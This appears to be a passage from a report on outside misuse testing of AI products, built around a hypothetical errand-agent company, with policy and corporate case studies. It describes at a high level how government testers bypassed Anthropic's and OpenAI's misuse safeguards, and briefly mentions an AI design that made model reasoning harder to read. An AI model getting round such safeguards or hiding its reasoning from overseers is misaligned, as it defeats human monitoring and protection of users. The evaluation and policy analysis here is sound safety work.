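The engineers first add a week's delay to any change of trusted contact. The social worker tests this repair by closing the account and opening a new one that names her friend as the trusted contact from the start. The delay blocks her original method but doesn't fix the underlying weakness, which is that the company takes the carer's word for what the customer wants.

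Anthropic had the same problem on a larger scale. Government testers found a general way around its system for detecting harmful conversations. Anthropic restructured the system to deal with the whole class of attack instead of blocking only that method.

Some weaknesses in AI models have no known fix. A programmer can often repair ordinary software by changing a few lines. But researchers have tried for over a decade to stop certain images from fooling image-recognition systems, and Sinha and colleagues say there has been little progress. For such weaknesses, they recommend surrounding the model with several safeguards, so that an attack has to defeat all of them and takes more resources.

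UK AISI tested OpenAI's biological safeguards through many rounds of attack and repair, producing more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI dealt with some by changing the product, some by changing how it enforced its rules, and others by retraining the AI systems that monitor for dangerous conversations. Testing the complete product was especially valuable because UK AISI found settings that let harmful material through without any check.

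Towards the end, UK AISI could still find attacks that worked against the whole system, but these required sophisticated techniques and set off many alarms. OpenAI concluded that a real attacker, unlike the testers, would probably have lost the account before finishing.

This is real progress, but the conclusion depends on bans working. The scientists Anthropic banned over the chikungunya application were back within days, and an attacker who spreads his attempts over 50 accounts may trigger few alerts on any one of them. Outsiders can't easily check the improvement, because UK AISI's post, *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, leaves the details of the findings to the companies.

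For its second repair, the errand company proposes writing to the customer at home to ask her to confirm her trusted contact by phone. The social worker points out that the carer may open the customer's letters, so they agree that a staff member will call instead and ask to speak to the customer alone. The call costs far more than a delay and will not stop every thief, but a carer would now have to coach or impersonate the customer to get past it.

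A retest should include honest users. The company asks 20 families to set up accounts under the new rules and finds that customers with severe dementia can't complete the call. It then accepts a document showing that someone has legal authority to act for these customers instead. The investigator has to test that route too, because thieves will try it.

The company can also turn each finding into an automated test. Before releasing its image generator DALL·E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 produce many more requests like those its red team had written. A second GPT-4 system checked whether the product refused or safely rewrote each one. Such tests are cheap to repeat after every update, and Ahmad and colleagues recommend them partly because human red teaming is expensive. They are good for detecting old problems that return, but they shouldn't be expected to find new ones.

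### Reporting

The final report should let a reader judge how much the testers could have found. OpenAI's publications on its models have listed which versions the red team tested and when, the subjects it covered, and the testers' backgrounds. The errand company should also report what its assessment left out. For example, its testers used a pretend bank and never tried a theft that took longer than a month.

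The report should list each finding with its rating, the repair, the result of the retest, and the name of whoever is responsible for anything still open. Before it goes to the managers who decide on the release, the testers should see it so they can object if someone has softened their conclusions. A customer's family needs a shorter version with a plain statement of what the agent cannot protect against.

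Other companies may have the same weakness. Sinha and colleagues cite a case in which researchers told OpenAI they had found a way to extract training data from its models. OpenAI fixed the problem, but Google later released models with the same flaw. Better coordination might have prevented this. Once its own repair works, the errand company should tell other makers of AI agents about the trusted-contact problem, as well as the banks whose clerks will take the calls.

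Ahmad and colleagues warn that findings can go out of date quickly because companies keep changing their products after release. The errand company should therefore list the changes that would require a new assessment. A new underlying model is an obvious one, and the investigator adds any update that lets the agent open a bank account.

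## Why companies resist warnings and how advisers gain weight

The errand company's testers have found a serious flaw, and everyone agrees that a private phone call to confirm each customer's trusted contact would fix it. Suppose hiring and training people to make these calls would delay the release by a month. A good report may not persuade the managers to wait, because a delay would mostly hurt people inside the company and help people outside it.

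### When waiting is right for everyone but the company

The table compares a month's delay with releasing the agent on time. The figures are invented.

| Effect of the delay | For the company | For society |
|---|---|---|
| Profit lost during the month | −$1 million | −$1 million |
| Customers lost to a rival | −$2 million | 0 |
| Help that waiting customers go without | 0 | −$1 million |
| Thefts prevented | +$0.5 million | +$6 million |
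| Total | −$2.5 million | +$4 million |

Customers who sign up with a rival cost the company $2 million, but the rival gains the same amount, so society loses nothing. The thefts would cost customers $6 million (the table doesn't count the thieves' gains as a benefit). The company would refund only $0.5 million of this, so preventing the thefts would save it only that much. A manager who looks after the company's money will therefore release on time, even if he wishes no customer harm.

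He may add that customers will go to a rival whose agent has the same flaw. If $2 million of the thefts moved to the rival, the delay would prevent only $4 million, and society's gain would fall to $2 million. Waiting would still be right, but if $4 million moved, society would gain nothing by waiting.

Liability can change the manager's decision. If the company had to repay every theft that the flaw made possible, waiting would save it $6 million and cost it $3 million. In practice, it would repay only what customers could prove, and an elderly woman whose carer opens her letters may never learn that he robbed her. If customers could prove 40% of the losses, the company would owe $2.4 million and would still release on time. It would wait only if they could prove more than half, or if courts awarded extra damages to account for undiscovered thefts.

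If a rule required every maker of such agents to confirm trusted contacts before release, the rival would have to wait too, and the delay would cost the company $1 million instead of $3 million. But the rule would need a penalty, because a company that broke it while its rival obeyed would keep the month's profit and take the rival's customers. If those customers are also worth $2 million, cheating would bring in $3 million and cost $0.5 million in refunds. The company would obey only if the expected penalty (the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught) exceeded $2.5 million. If it also had to repay the 40% of thefts that customers could prove, an expected penalty of just over $0.6 million would be enough.

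### How warnings lose inside the company

These calculations assume that the manager knows about the $6 million, but usually nobody does, because prevented misuse leaves little trace. If the phone calls to pensioners work, the finance department will ask next year why the company is paying for them.

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of whom had worked on AI ethics at technology companies. One of them, whom they call James, had interned at a company that made money by keeping users engaged. His job was to link the platform to real harm so convincingly that managers would expect to lose more money by doing nothing than by slowing users down, but he never saw evidence that strong.

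Product staff have no such trouble showing results, because a launch has a date and brings in revenue. Leaders at these companies set the launch dates and judged teams by figures such as monthly users, so an engineer who stopped to look for harm risked her promotion. Academics had repeatedly criticised one part of a large company for racial bias in its algorithms. A director there told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult the company's fairness team, because the company was well managed and fairness problems rarely surfaced.

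Other research suggests that these experiences are common. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people in industry who work on responsible AI. More than 120 mention that companies often give this work lower priority than other AI development, and many report that leaders push back when it costs money or delays a launch. Start-ups struggle with this work more than large firms do.

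Most of this evidence comes from interviews and surveys, and people tend to think their own work deserves more funding. Much of it also concerns fairness and privacy rather than crime. A fraud investigator might be taken more seriously than an ethicist because bank statements can document victims' losses, but she would face the same launch dates.

Reorganisations can undo an adviser's influence. James had three bosses in a three-month internship. OpenAI's Preparedness team, which dealt with catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, lost two heads in less than a year, and the company then spread the team's work across several others, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. OpenAI said it had put one advisory group in charge of safety governance, with one-year terms for its leaders, to balance continuity with fresh views. That design may be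 sensible, but an outside adviser would still have had to work out whom to contact.

Stricter safeguards also turn away honest users, as the errand company found with customers who have severe dementia. A company's fear of losing such customers is partly a bad incentive and partly a good reason to resist a safeguard, because their access matters too. But product teams often guess at a safeguard's drawbacks. Dave, another of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed, repeatedly heard the concern that ethical changes would make models less accurate, and found that in practice they didn't. An adviser should measure how many honest users a safeguard turns away before someone else offers an estimate.

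Finally, a written warning can become evidence. If the investigator writes that carers will use the agent to steal, a robbed customer's lawyer can later show that the company knew. Managers therefore have a reason to discuss the risk only in private conversation, or not to ask about it at all. Liability can make this worse, because the same law that makes waiting cheaper than releasing also gives companies more reason to stay ignorant, unless courts punish them for failing to look.

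### Facebook and the Russian accounts

In the spring of 2016, a Facebook expert on Russian cyberwarfare noticed something suspicious and told Stamos, whose team found that Russian hackers seemed to be probing the accounts of people connected to the US presidential campaigns. Months later, the team found accounts offering journalists information from stolen emails. Stamos told the company's general counsel and then started a wider investigation on his own authority. These details come from a New York Times investigation, based on more than 50 interviews, that The Press Democrat republished.

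Zuckerberg and Sandberg did not learn of the Russian activity until 9 December 2016, nine months after the security team first saw it, according to Axios' *An Ugly Truth* (2021). Stamos said he had briefed the people in his reporting chain. Sandberg was angry that he had investigated without approval, which she said had exposed the company to legal risk.

Sandberg and Zuckerberg nevertheless expanded the investigation. Resistance grew when the team wanted to publish its findings. Joel Kaplan, a Facebook executive with close ties to Republicans, argued that Republicans would accuse the company of siding with Democrats. He also warned that ordinary users might be outraged to learn that fake pages had deceived them. Sandberg agreed with him, and the paper Facebook published in April 2017 did not contain the word "Russia". The company disclosed about $100,000 of Russian advertising that September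 and acknowledged in October that close to 126 million people had seen Russian posts.

Stamos has a more mundane explanation for part of the delay. In 2018 he said that fighting organised propaganda had been "nobody's job" at Facebook in 2016, because his team was looking for more technically sophisticated attacks. CyberScoop's *Facebook’s former security boss embarks on apology tour* reports that he also blamed journalists and intelligence agencies for reacting too slowly. Facebook's leaders defended their record, and *Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg under fire over planted stories* (Youn, 2018) reports that one executive denied blocking investigations.

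Fear of legal exposure, of angry users and of a political party all played a part at Facebook. A list of commercial incentives would miss the last of these. Nothing in these accounts suggests that a launch date or a rival mattered. In a note to colleagues before he left, Stamos blamed the company's troubles on "tens of thousands of small decisions" over a decade. This seems right as a general account of how incentives work, because people rarely decide to ignore a warning and more often make a reasonable choice to deal with something else first.

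### Twitter's head of security

Twitter hired Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker, to run its security in late 2020, after intruders had taken over the accounts of several famous people. It fired him in January 2022. That July he sent a complaint to US authorities, alleging that about half of Twitter's staff had broad access to its internal systems and that foreign governments had placed agents among them.

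Much of Zatko's complaint is about how Twitter's executives handled bad news. He said they had told him to describe the company's security problems to the board orally instead of in a detailed written report, and had removed the worst findings from an outside consultant's study. He also said that executives could earn bonuses of up to $10 million for increasing the number of daily users, but nothing specifically for reducing spam. In September 2022, he testified to the US Senate that he had told an executive he was confident a foreign agent worked at Twitter. He said the executive asked what it mattered if there were more, since they already had one.

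If Zatko is right, Twitter is a clearer case than Facebook of leaders who avoided written warnings and rewarded growth. But Twitter said it had fired him for poor performance and weak leadership, and that his complaint was full of inaccuracies. A dismissed executive also has a motive to blame his employer. The danger from insiders was real, however. In August 2022, a jury convicted a former Twitter employee of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia, for conduct years before Zatko arrived.

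### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. All three worked on keeping models safe and obedient rather than on preventing people from misusing them, but an adviser on misuse would depend on employees like them. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

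The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal article, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September, a news site reported details of a new technique in OpenAI's Astra that made the model's reasoning harder to read, and OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who was helping METR with its investigation. The company dismissed all three a week later.

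According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that he was fired for how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR had been his job. Balesni said he had heard that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI told Wang that she had repeatedly opened an executive's e-mail. She said she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, had opened one sensitive message by mistake, and had reported it at once. All three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak.

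In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI's research leaders said an investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the three fired researchers had described. They also said the company doesn't fire people for raising concerns. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI adds that the three had broken its rules more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. A spokeswoman said Signal was not an approved channel, but that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals.

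Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI has published no evidence of the breach, though it has ordinary reasons to keep personnel matters private. The design of a leading model is worth a great deal to a rival, so any company would investigate such a leak. But Korbak and Balesni had been pressing OpenAI to keep its models' reasoning readable and to give outsiders more access, and people who annoy their managers like this may get less benefit of the doubt when something goes wrong.

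The effect on other employees depends less on who is right. Korbak said that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties, and The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes Wang as worrying that staff will be too frightened to tell auditors what is going on. Both have an interest in saying so. Still, an employee who hears that two colleagues lost their jobs partly over contact with an evaluator, and doesn't know which contact was forbidden, would be sensible to avoid all of it.

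Balesni had proposed that AI companies jointly promise not to build models whose reasoning humans can't read, and OpenAI's leaders agreed after the dismissals that preserving humans' ability to read that reasoning requires an industry-wide commitment. The argument for a shared rule is that a company that gives up a faster design alone may lose customers to a rival that uses it.

### Assigned critics and sincere ones

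A company that knows it resists bad news may appoint someone to argue against each release. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, has tested whether an assigned devil's advocate works as well as someone who actually disagrees. She describes two of her experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

In one experiment, groups of four people sat at a table with partitions between them and discussed by computer how much money an injured person should receive. They could choose among eight ranges, and everyone began with a low figure. The experimenters had secretly written the messages that each participant saw. In some groups all the messages favoured a low figure, and in others one dissenter argued for a high one. Some participants believed this was the dissenter's real opinion and others believed the experimenter had asked for it, but the dissenter's arguments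 were the same in both cases.

People who faced a sincere dissenter produced more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for their original view.

In the other experiment, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*) gave groups a management problem and afterwards asked participants for as many solutions as they could think of. They compared sincere dissent with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real view nobody knew, one known to disagree with the assigned argument, and one known to believe it. Sincere dissent led to more and better solutions than any of them. Even a person who believed what she was saying lost her effect once the others knew someone had asked her to say it. Nemeth suspects people argue differently with someone playing a part, because they can't hope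 to change her mind.

These experiments measured thoughts and ideas during a short session, not the quality of decisions, and typed messages are a poor substitute for disagreeing with a colleague in an ongoing working relationship. Later work on real disagreement found mostly similar results. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Groups whose members really disagreed were less inclined to look only for information that supported their favourite option, and real disagreement helped more than a devil's advocate did.

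A devil's advocate may still be useful where people already disagree. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) studied groups that repeatedly decided whether to keep putting money into a losing choice. The tendency to keep investing fell in groups that had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate. Perhaps doubters felt freer to speak because someone had been assigned to disagree.

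Nemeth is sceptical of red teams too, because their members are also playing a part. This seems too harsh on teams that test products. When the social worker exposed the trusted-contact flaw, it didn't matter whether she was sincere, because the engineers could see that her method worked. Nemeth's findings apply better to the meeting afterwards, where people argue over whether the flaw should delay the release. The errand company should invite someone who thinks it should, and avoid introducing that person as the critic.

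### Persuasion and its limits

Advisers without formal powers have to persuade. Kate, whom Ali and colleagues also interviewed, almost never used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams, and told them she was there to help them make a better product. Dave found out who had the most influence on a team before he presented his results. Deng and colleagues found that companies also invest more when they expect regulation or when customers ask for a protection. If two large banks refused to take calls from any agent that hadn't confirmed its customer's trusted contact, the investigator would probably win her argument quickly.

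But arguments about profit work only for harms that also hurt the company. Deng and colleagues cite several studies in which such arguments led companies to adopt superficial measures to protect their reputations. A husband who uses a voice-cloning service to frighten his wife may be a loyal, paying customer. For cases like this, an adviser needs rights that don't depend on her ability to win the company over.

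### Rights that give a warning weight

The least demanding way to give advisers more weight is to guarantee them an answer. For each serious finding, a named manager would have ten working days to state in writing whether the company will make the recommended repair, choose another one or accept the risk, and why. Failing to answer would count as a breach, and a manager who accepted a risk would have to sign that decision. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of people who audit algorithms said they had made recommendations that nobody carried out. Some of those recommendations may have been bad, and written answers would help show which.

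Requiring managers to answer findings takes up their time and can make the answers less candid. A manager who must answer forty findings will answer them all badly, so the adviser should reserve the duty for the few that matter most. Company lawyers will also treat each answer as possible evidence in court, and may try to make it meaningless. They might route findings through the legal department to keep them confidential, and METR's access at Anthropic already excludes legally privileged documents. The errand company should agree in advance that its evaluator will see both the findings and the answers.

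A direct line to the board helps when executives filter the news. Facebook's directors demanded to know why they were hearing about the Russian accounts so late, and Zatko said Twitter's directors received a misleading picture. Stamos had access to the audit committee, but when he spoke frankly to its members, Sandberg treated it as a betrayal (she later apologised, by his account). A regular private meeting between the adviser and a few directors would make frank reports routine, because nobody would have to decide to go over an executive's head.

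Directors are part-time, however, and most know little about fraud or stalking. They may also have little power. At Facebook, for example, Zuckerberg held about 60% of the votes and had approved many of the directors. OpenAI said in 2024 that its safety committee would become an independent board committee, according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI disbands another safety team, head advisor for 'AGI Readiness' resigns*. The three researchers wrote to that committee only after they had lost their jobs, though Balesni said he had discussed his proposal with a board member in the summer.

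A right to delay a release gives the adviser the most influence. Interviewees in Ali and colleagues' study wanted leaders to let ethics staff require changes before a launch, and a limited version of that power would suit the errand company. Its investigator could postpone a release once, for up to two weeks, if she named the test or repair that needed the time. The chief executive would then decide whether to release and sign a written explanation.

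On the figures above, a two-week delay would cost the company roughly $1.5 million and make customers wait for a useful product. The investigator would also have to face the colleagues whose launch she had stopped, so she might never use her right to stop one. Even then, the right may do most of its good by giving engineers a reason to consult her in the spring instead of the week before release. Several interviewees had found that early consultation went well and that late objections caused most of the friction.

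The most obvious remedy in the OpenAI case is protected contact with staff. Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter* reports that 13 current and former employees of AI companies asked in 2024 for an end to retaliation and an anonymous way to report risks. Korbak also wants clear rules on how employees may deal with auditors. The rules should specify which channels staff may use and which subjects are off limits, such as the design of an unreleased model. They should also guarantee that nobody is punished for following them.

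The errand company could add that it will not fire anyone who has recently spoken to its evaluator until a director outside that person's chain of command has read the evidence, and that it will give the employee its reasons in writing. This would delay firing someone who really had leaked secrets, and a guilty employee might talk to the evaluator just for protection. The company could suspend that person's access while the director reads the file. A vague rule can cause problems too. In the week he left OpenAI, Balesni saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why, since Altman had already promised the auditors access like an employee's. According to thezvi, he said nobody had a good answer.

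### The case against a veto

There are good reasons not to give an outside adviser the right to stop a release altogether, though this might seem better than a two-week delay. Axon announced Taser drones even though its board had voted against them, and results like that make people want a veto.

An outside adviser's incentives can be as skewed as the company's, but toward caution. People will blame her if she approves a product that thieves then use, but hardly anyone will notice the customers who go without a product she blocks. Suppose a second month of work on the errand agent would prevent another $0.5 million of theft but again cost society $2 million in lost profit and lost help. An adviser who counts only thefts will still insist on the extra month.

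She may also know too little to decide. An expert on theft by carers can say how the agent would help a thief, but not how much it would help a man who can no longer hold a pen. Specialists tend to overrate the threats in their own field, and a veto would let them set policy based on those overestimates. Metwally's complaint about terrorism experts who shaped platforms' rules without answering to anybody would apply more strongly to experts who could give orders.

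Giving the adviser a veto would probably mean she learns less, because engineers will tell a critic about a half-finished repair more readily than they will tell someone who can cancel their product. The company would also have a stronger reason to choose a lenient adviser, and after a disaster its managers could say that she had approved the release. The decision to release a product should stay with executives whom directors can dismiss and customers can sue.

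These objections are weaker for catastrophic threats. If a model might help someone start a pandemic, too much caution does far less harm than too little, so somebody other than the company should be able to say no. But this is a stronger argument for giving that power to a public authority, which has to give reasons and face appeals, than to a consultant the company chose. An authority can also stop every competing company, not just the one an adviser works for.

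The errand company decides against a veto. Its investigator can delay the release for two weeks, and its outside evaluator may publish on release day that she had asked for more time.

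## What laws and public commitments require

The errand company let its evaluator publish by choice. The rules on outside review apply almost entirely to companies that train the most capable models. If the errand company rents its model from one of them, as many makers of AI agents do, its supplier would face the requirements shown in the table in December 2026.

| Measure | Status | Must the outsider know about misuse? | Must the outsider be independent? | If the company refuses |
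|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Binding law; signing the Code is optional | Technical expertise only, but tests must match real attackers' abilities | Yes, with two exemptions | Fines of up to 3% of turnover |
| California's SB 53 | Binding law | No | No, but the company must disclose its use of outsiders | No penalty for having no outsider; fines for failing to disclose |
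| US executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary programme | Yes, about hacking | Government agencies do the testing | No legal penalty |
| White House Accord | Public promise | No | Yes, but nobody has defined the word | No legal penalty |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Expertise in model safety; panels on particular risks may advise the regulator | Yes | Fines of up to $1 million a day |

### The European Code

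Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose a fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog. It can also commission independent evaluations, with access to source code, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains.

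The Code of Practice describes one way to comply. Companies may decline to sign it, but they must then "demonstrate compliance through other means", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Most of the developers concerned have signed, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the Code's rules on external evaluation. Signatories must have "qualified independent external evaluators" assess their models for systemic risk, which roughly means large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The evaluators need relevant technical expertise, academic or professional, and must follow strict security rules. The company gives them adequate access, which can include the model's written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards.

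A company does not have to use the evaluators if its model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or if it has made reasonable efforts to find evaluators and failed. The second exemption is understandable, since suitable experts are scarce. But a company that offers poor terms two weeks before release will also fail to find anyone, so how strict the exemption is depends on what efforts the Commission accepts as reasonable.

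Nothing in this summary requires an evaluator to have studied terrorists or thieves, but the Code also requires tests that match "the capabilities of potential misuse actors", in the words of the Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). A company can hardly meet that requirement without somebody who knows what those actors can do. A critic who wants misuse experts involved should probably start by asking the company who described the attackers and how that person knew.

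The Code would not help with theft by carers. The experts who led the drafting of its *Safety & Security Chapter* assumed that it would bind only about 5 to 15 companies. They wanted it to cover only risks specific to the most capable models, and a dishonest carer can use a much weaker one.

### Three state laws

In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (3 September 2026), Bores, Gounardes and colleagues described the laws of New York, Illinois and California as the three strongest that any state had enacted. They also said that AI was advancing faster than governments were likely to act, and asked the laboratories to agree on a slower pace that third parties could verify. All their examples of danger involved models misbehaving, not people misusing them.

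California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is mainly a disclosure law. A large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including how it uses third parties to assess them, and must report how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing each new frontier model. It can comply even if it reports that they were hardly involved. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

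New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The sponsors of the federal FRONTIER Act treat Illinois's SB 315 as closely related to the other two. A developer should still check each state's terms on auditors, because similar laws can differ on this point.

### The June executive order

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order asking developers to give federal agencies their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had set the limit at 90 days. The order rules out any mandatory licence, and all testing is subject to "nondisclosure requirements", according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*.

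The testers would know a lot about hacking, which is one kind of misuse. Security agencies use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models qualify, and David Sacks said the order was meant only for models that are much better at hacking than earlier ones. A model that made fraud much easier but was no better at hacking would presumably not qualify.

A company that refuses the government access to its models breaks no law, but it may still worry about the consequences. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns in Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* that the government could use its role against companies in conflict with the administration. This is speculation, though the administration had already barred defence contractors from using Anthropic's technology.

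Outsiders can't check how the programme works. The White House had finished the testing framework by early August but had not published it, according to Channel Insider's *White House Meets OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic on AI Cyber Tests* (2026). A company can therefore truthfully advertise that the government tested its model and still not tell customers the results.

### The White House Accord

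On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. Trump called the one-page agreement "morally binding", and Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that nobody can enforce it in court.

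*White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (Western Journal, 2026) reproduces the signatories' commitments to four layers of control. The signatories will monitor their models in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. They will also work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", and an independent committee of the board will receive the reports. The commitments don't define independence or require a company to publish anything the auditor finds.

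On 3 December, the White House added dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce how it will introduce its controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls in place and "will aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee.

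Anthropic and OpenAI had already brought in outside evaluators by then, so the first deadline should be easy for them. A company could just as easily hire an auditor who knows nothing about criminals. The December statement describes controls that stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways, which is a misalignment problem. The Accord's mention of biosecurity and chemical threats gives critics a better basis for asking who on the audit team understands people who want to cause harm.

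### How companies kept their 2023 promises

Companies have made promises like these before. In 2023, the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the companies kept them.

The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had used an external red team. For each company and question, they searched for evidence in material the company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two of them scored all 480 combinations separately and agreed on 363, or about 76%. The whole group settled the rest by discussion.

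The average score was 52%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each scored 83%, or 25 points out of 30, and Apple scored 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

Companies did badly on the commitments most relevant to misuse expertise. Only Anthropic and OpenAI showed that their red teams had covered every danger listed in the red-teaming commitment, including weapons, cyberattacks and risks to society. Only Google and Inflection showed that their trust-and-safety teams took part in decisions before launch and had the tools to block malicious users.

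A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence, so a company may have kept a promise without saying so. This matters most for security, where secrecy can be sensible. The scoring was generous in other ways. The average for labelling AI-generated images and sound was 92%, partly because companies that made no products for generating them got the points automatically.

Even when a company earns a point on good evidence, that point may reveal little about what happens in practice. Anthropic was the only company to earn one for having a programme against insider threats, yet its contractors used its models without biological-weapons filters for eleven months in 2025 and 2026.

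Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments be specific, suit each company, and let the public verify the results, for instance through a report six months later. The Accord improves on the 2023 commitments by including auditors and, since December, dates. But its auditors report to the board, so critics in 2027 may again have to rely on what the companies choose to publish.

### The FRONTIER Act

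The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would turn much of this into law. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in July with support from both parties. In September he hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The bill was still a proposal in early December. If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

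The bill would require a yearly audit of any developer that had spent at least $1 billion on AI in the past three years and had revenue above $50 million. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have "a financial interest in the other", and payment could not depend on the results. The bill doesn't define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether Accenture's business with Anthropic would disqualify Faculty. The audit would check only whether the developer had followed its own plan, so a developer with a bad plan could still pass.

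The largest developers, with at least $10 billion in AI spending and revenue above $5 billion over the same period, would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Department of Commerce. The verifier would judge whether the plan was good enough and report at least every six months. The report would go to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not soften it first. The company would have 14 days to describe its repairs, and the verifier would then have seven days to say whether they were adequate. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend the model.

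Developers would still choose their own verifiers, as factories in Gujarat chose their auditors. Fathom, an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that the government's power to revoke licences would keep verifiers honest. The bill also lets the government order a second assessment to check the first, much like the repeat measurements in Gujarat. These second assessments could work well if the government ordered them often and without warning.

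Auditors would need staff or contractors with "technical expertise in the safety of frontier models", a requirement that a specialist in misalignment could meet. Knowledge of attackers would be optional. A verifier could obtain it by subcontracting part of its work to specialists, and the government could obtain it by consulting panels of experts on particular catastrophic risks about whom to license.

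The definition of catastrophic risk limits what any of these people would look for. It requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The only human misuse it clearly covers is getting help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons. It also covers theft by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, but not theft by a carer who uses a model.

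### Protection for whistleblowers and outside testers

California's law protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or certain people inside the company. Outside evaluators are not on that list, so the law would not obviously protect an employee who spoke to one. OpenAI's dismissed researchers say that speaking to outside evaluators got them into trouble. An adviser who is not an employee would need protection from another law or her contract.

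The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive covers contractors as well as employees, but the chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter thought existing protections left gaps. They recommended a dedicated reporting channel with anonymous communication, and the Commission's AI Office opened one in November 2025.

Federal whistleblower protection may be becoming less likely in the United States. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a June draft of the legislation that led to the FRONTIER Act, had a part on whistleblower protections, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July bill lists no such part. The bill would also stop states from regulating audits, transparency and incident reporting for catastrophic risks, though the summary does not list whistleblower protection among the subjects states could no longer regulate.

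A company may sue outside testers or close their accounts for attacking its product. Eight of the 16 companies that Wang and colleagues studied got no points for encouraging outsiders to report flaws. The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed verifiers from most lawsuits over a catastrophe they had failed to prevent. Few experts might take the job without this protection, but it would also leave victims with little recourse against a careless verifier. The act would not protect unlicensed researchers who find flaws on their own. A company can help them by promising in writing not to sue testers who follow its published rules.

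### The burden on small and open developers

Critics of mandatory review argue that it favours the biggest companies. An audit costs roughly the same whether a developer has fifty employees or five thousand, and a small developer may have nobody free to answer the auditor's questions. Delay also does more harm to a company with only one product. Developers who release their model's weights for anyone to download can't watch how people use the model, so they can't satisfy a reviewer who expects them to monitor accounts.

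Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, replies that the FRONTIER Act focuses on only a "handful of companies", as quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The figures support him. If a yearly audit cost $2 million, three years of audits would cost $6 million, or 0.6% of the $1 billion a developer must have spent before the requirement applies. Smaller developers of frontier models would only have to publish information and report serious incidents. The European Code also lets small firms comply in simpler ways.

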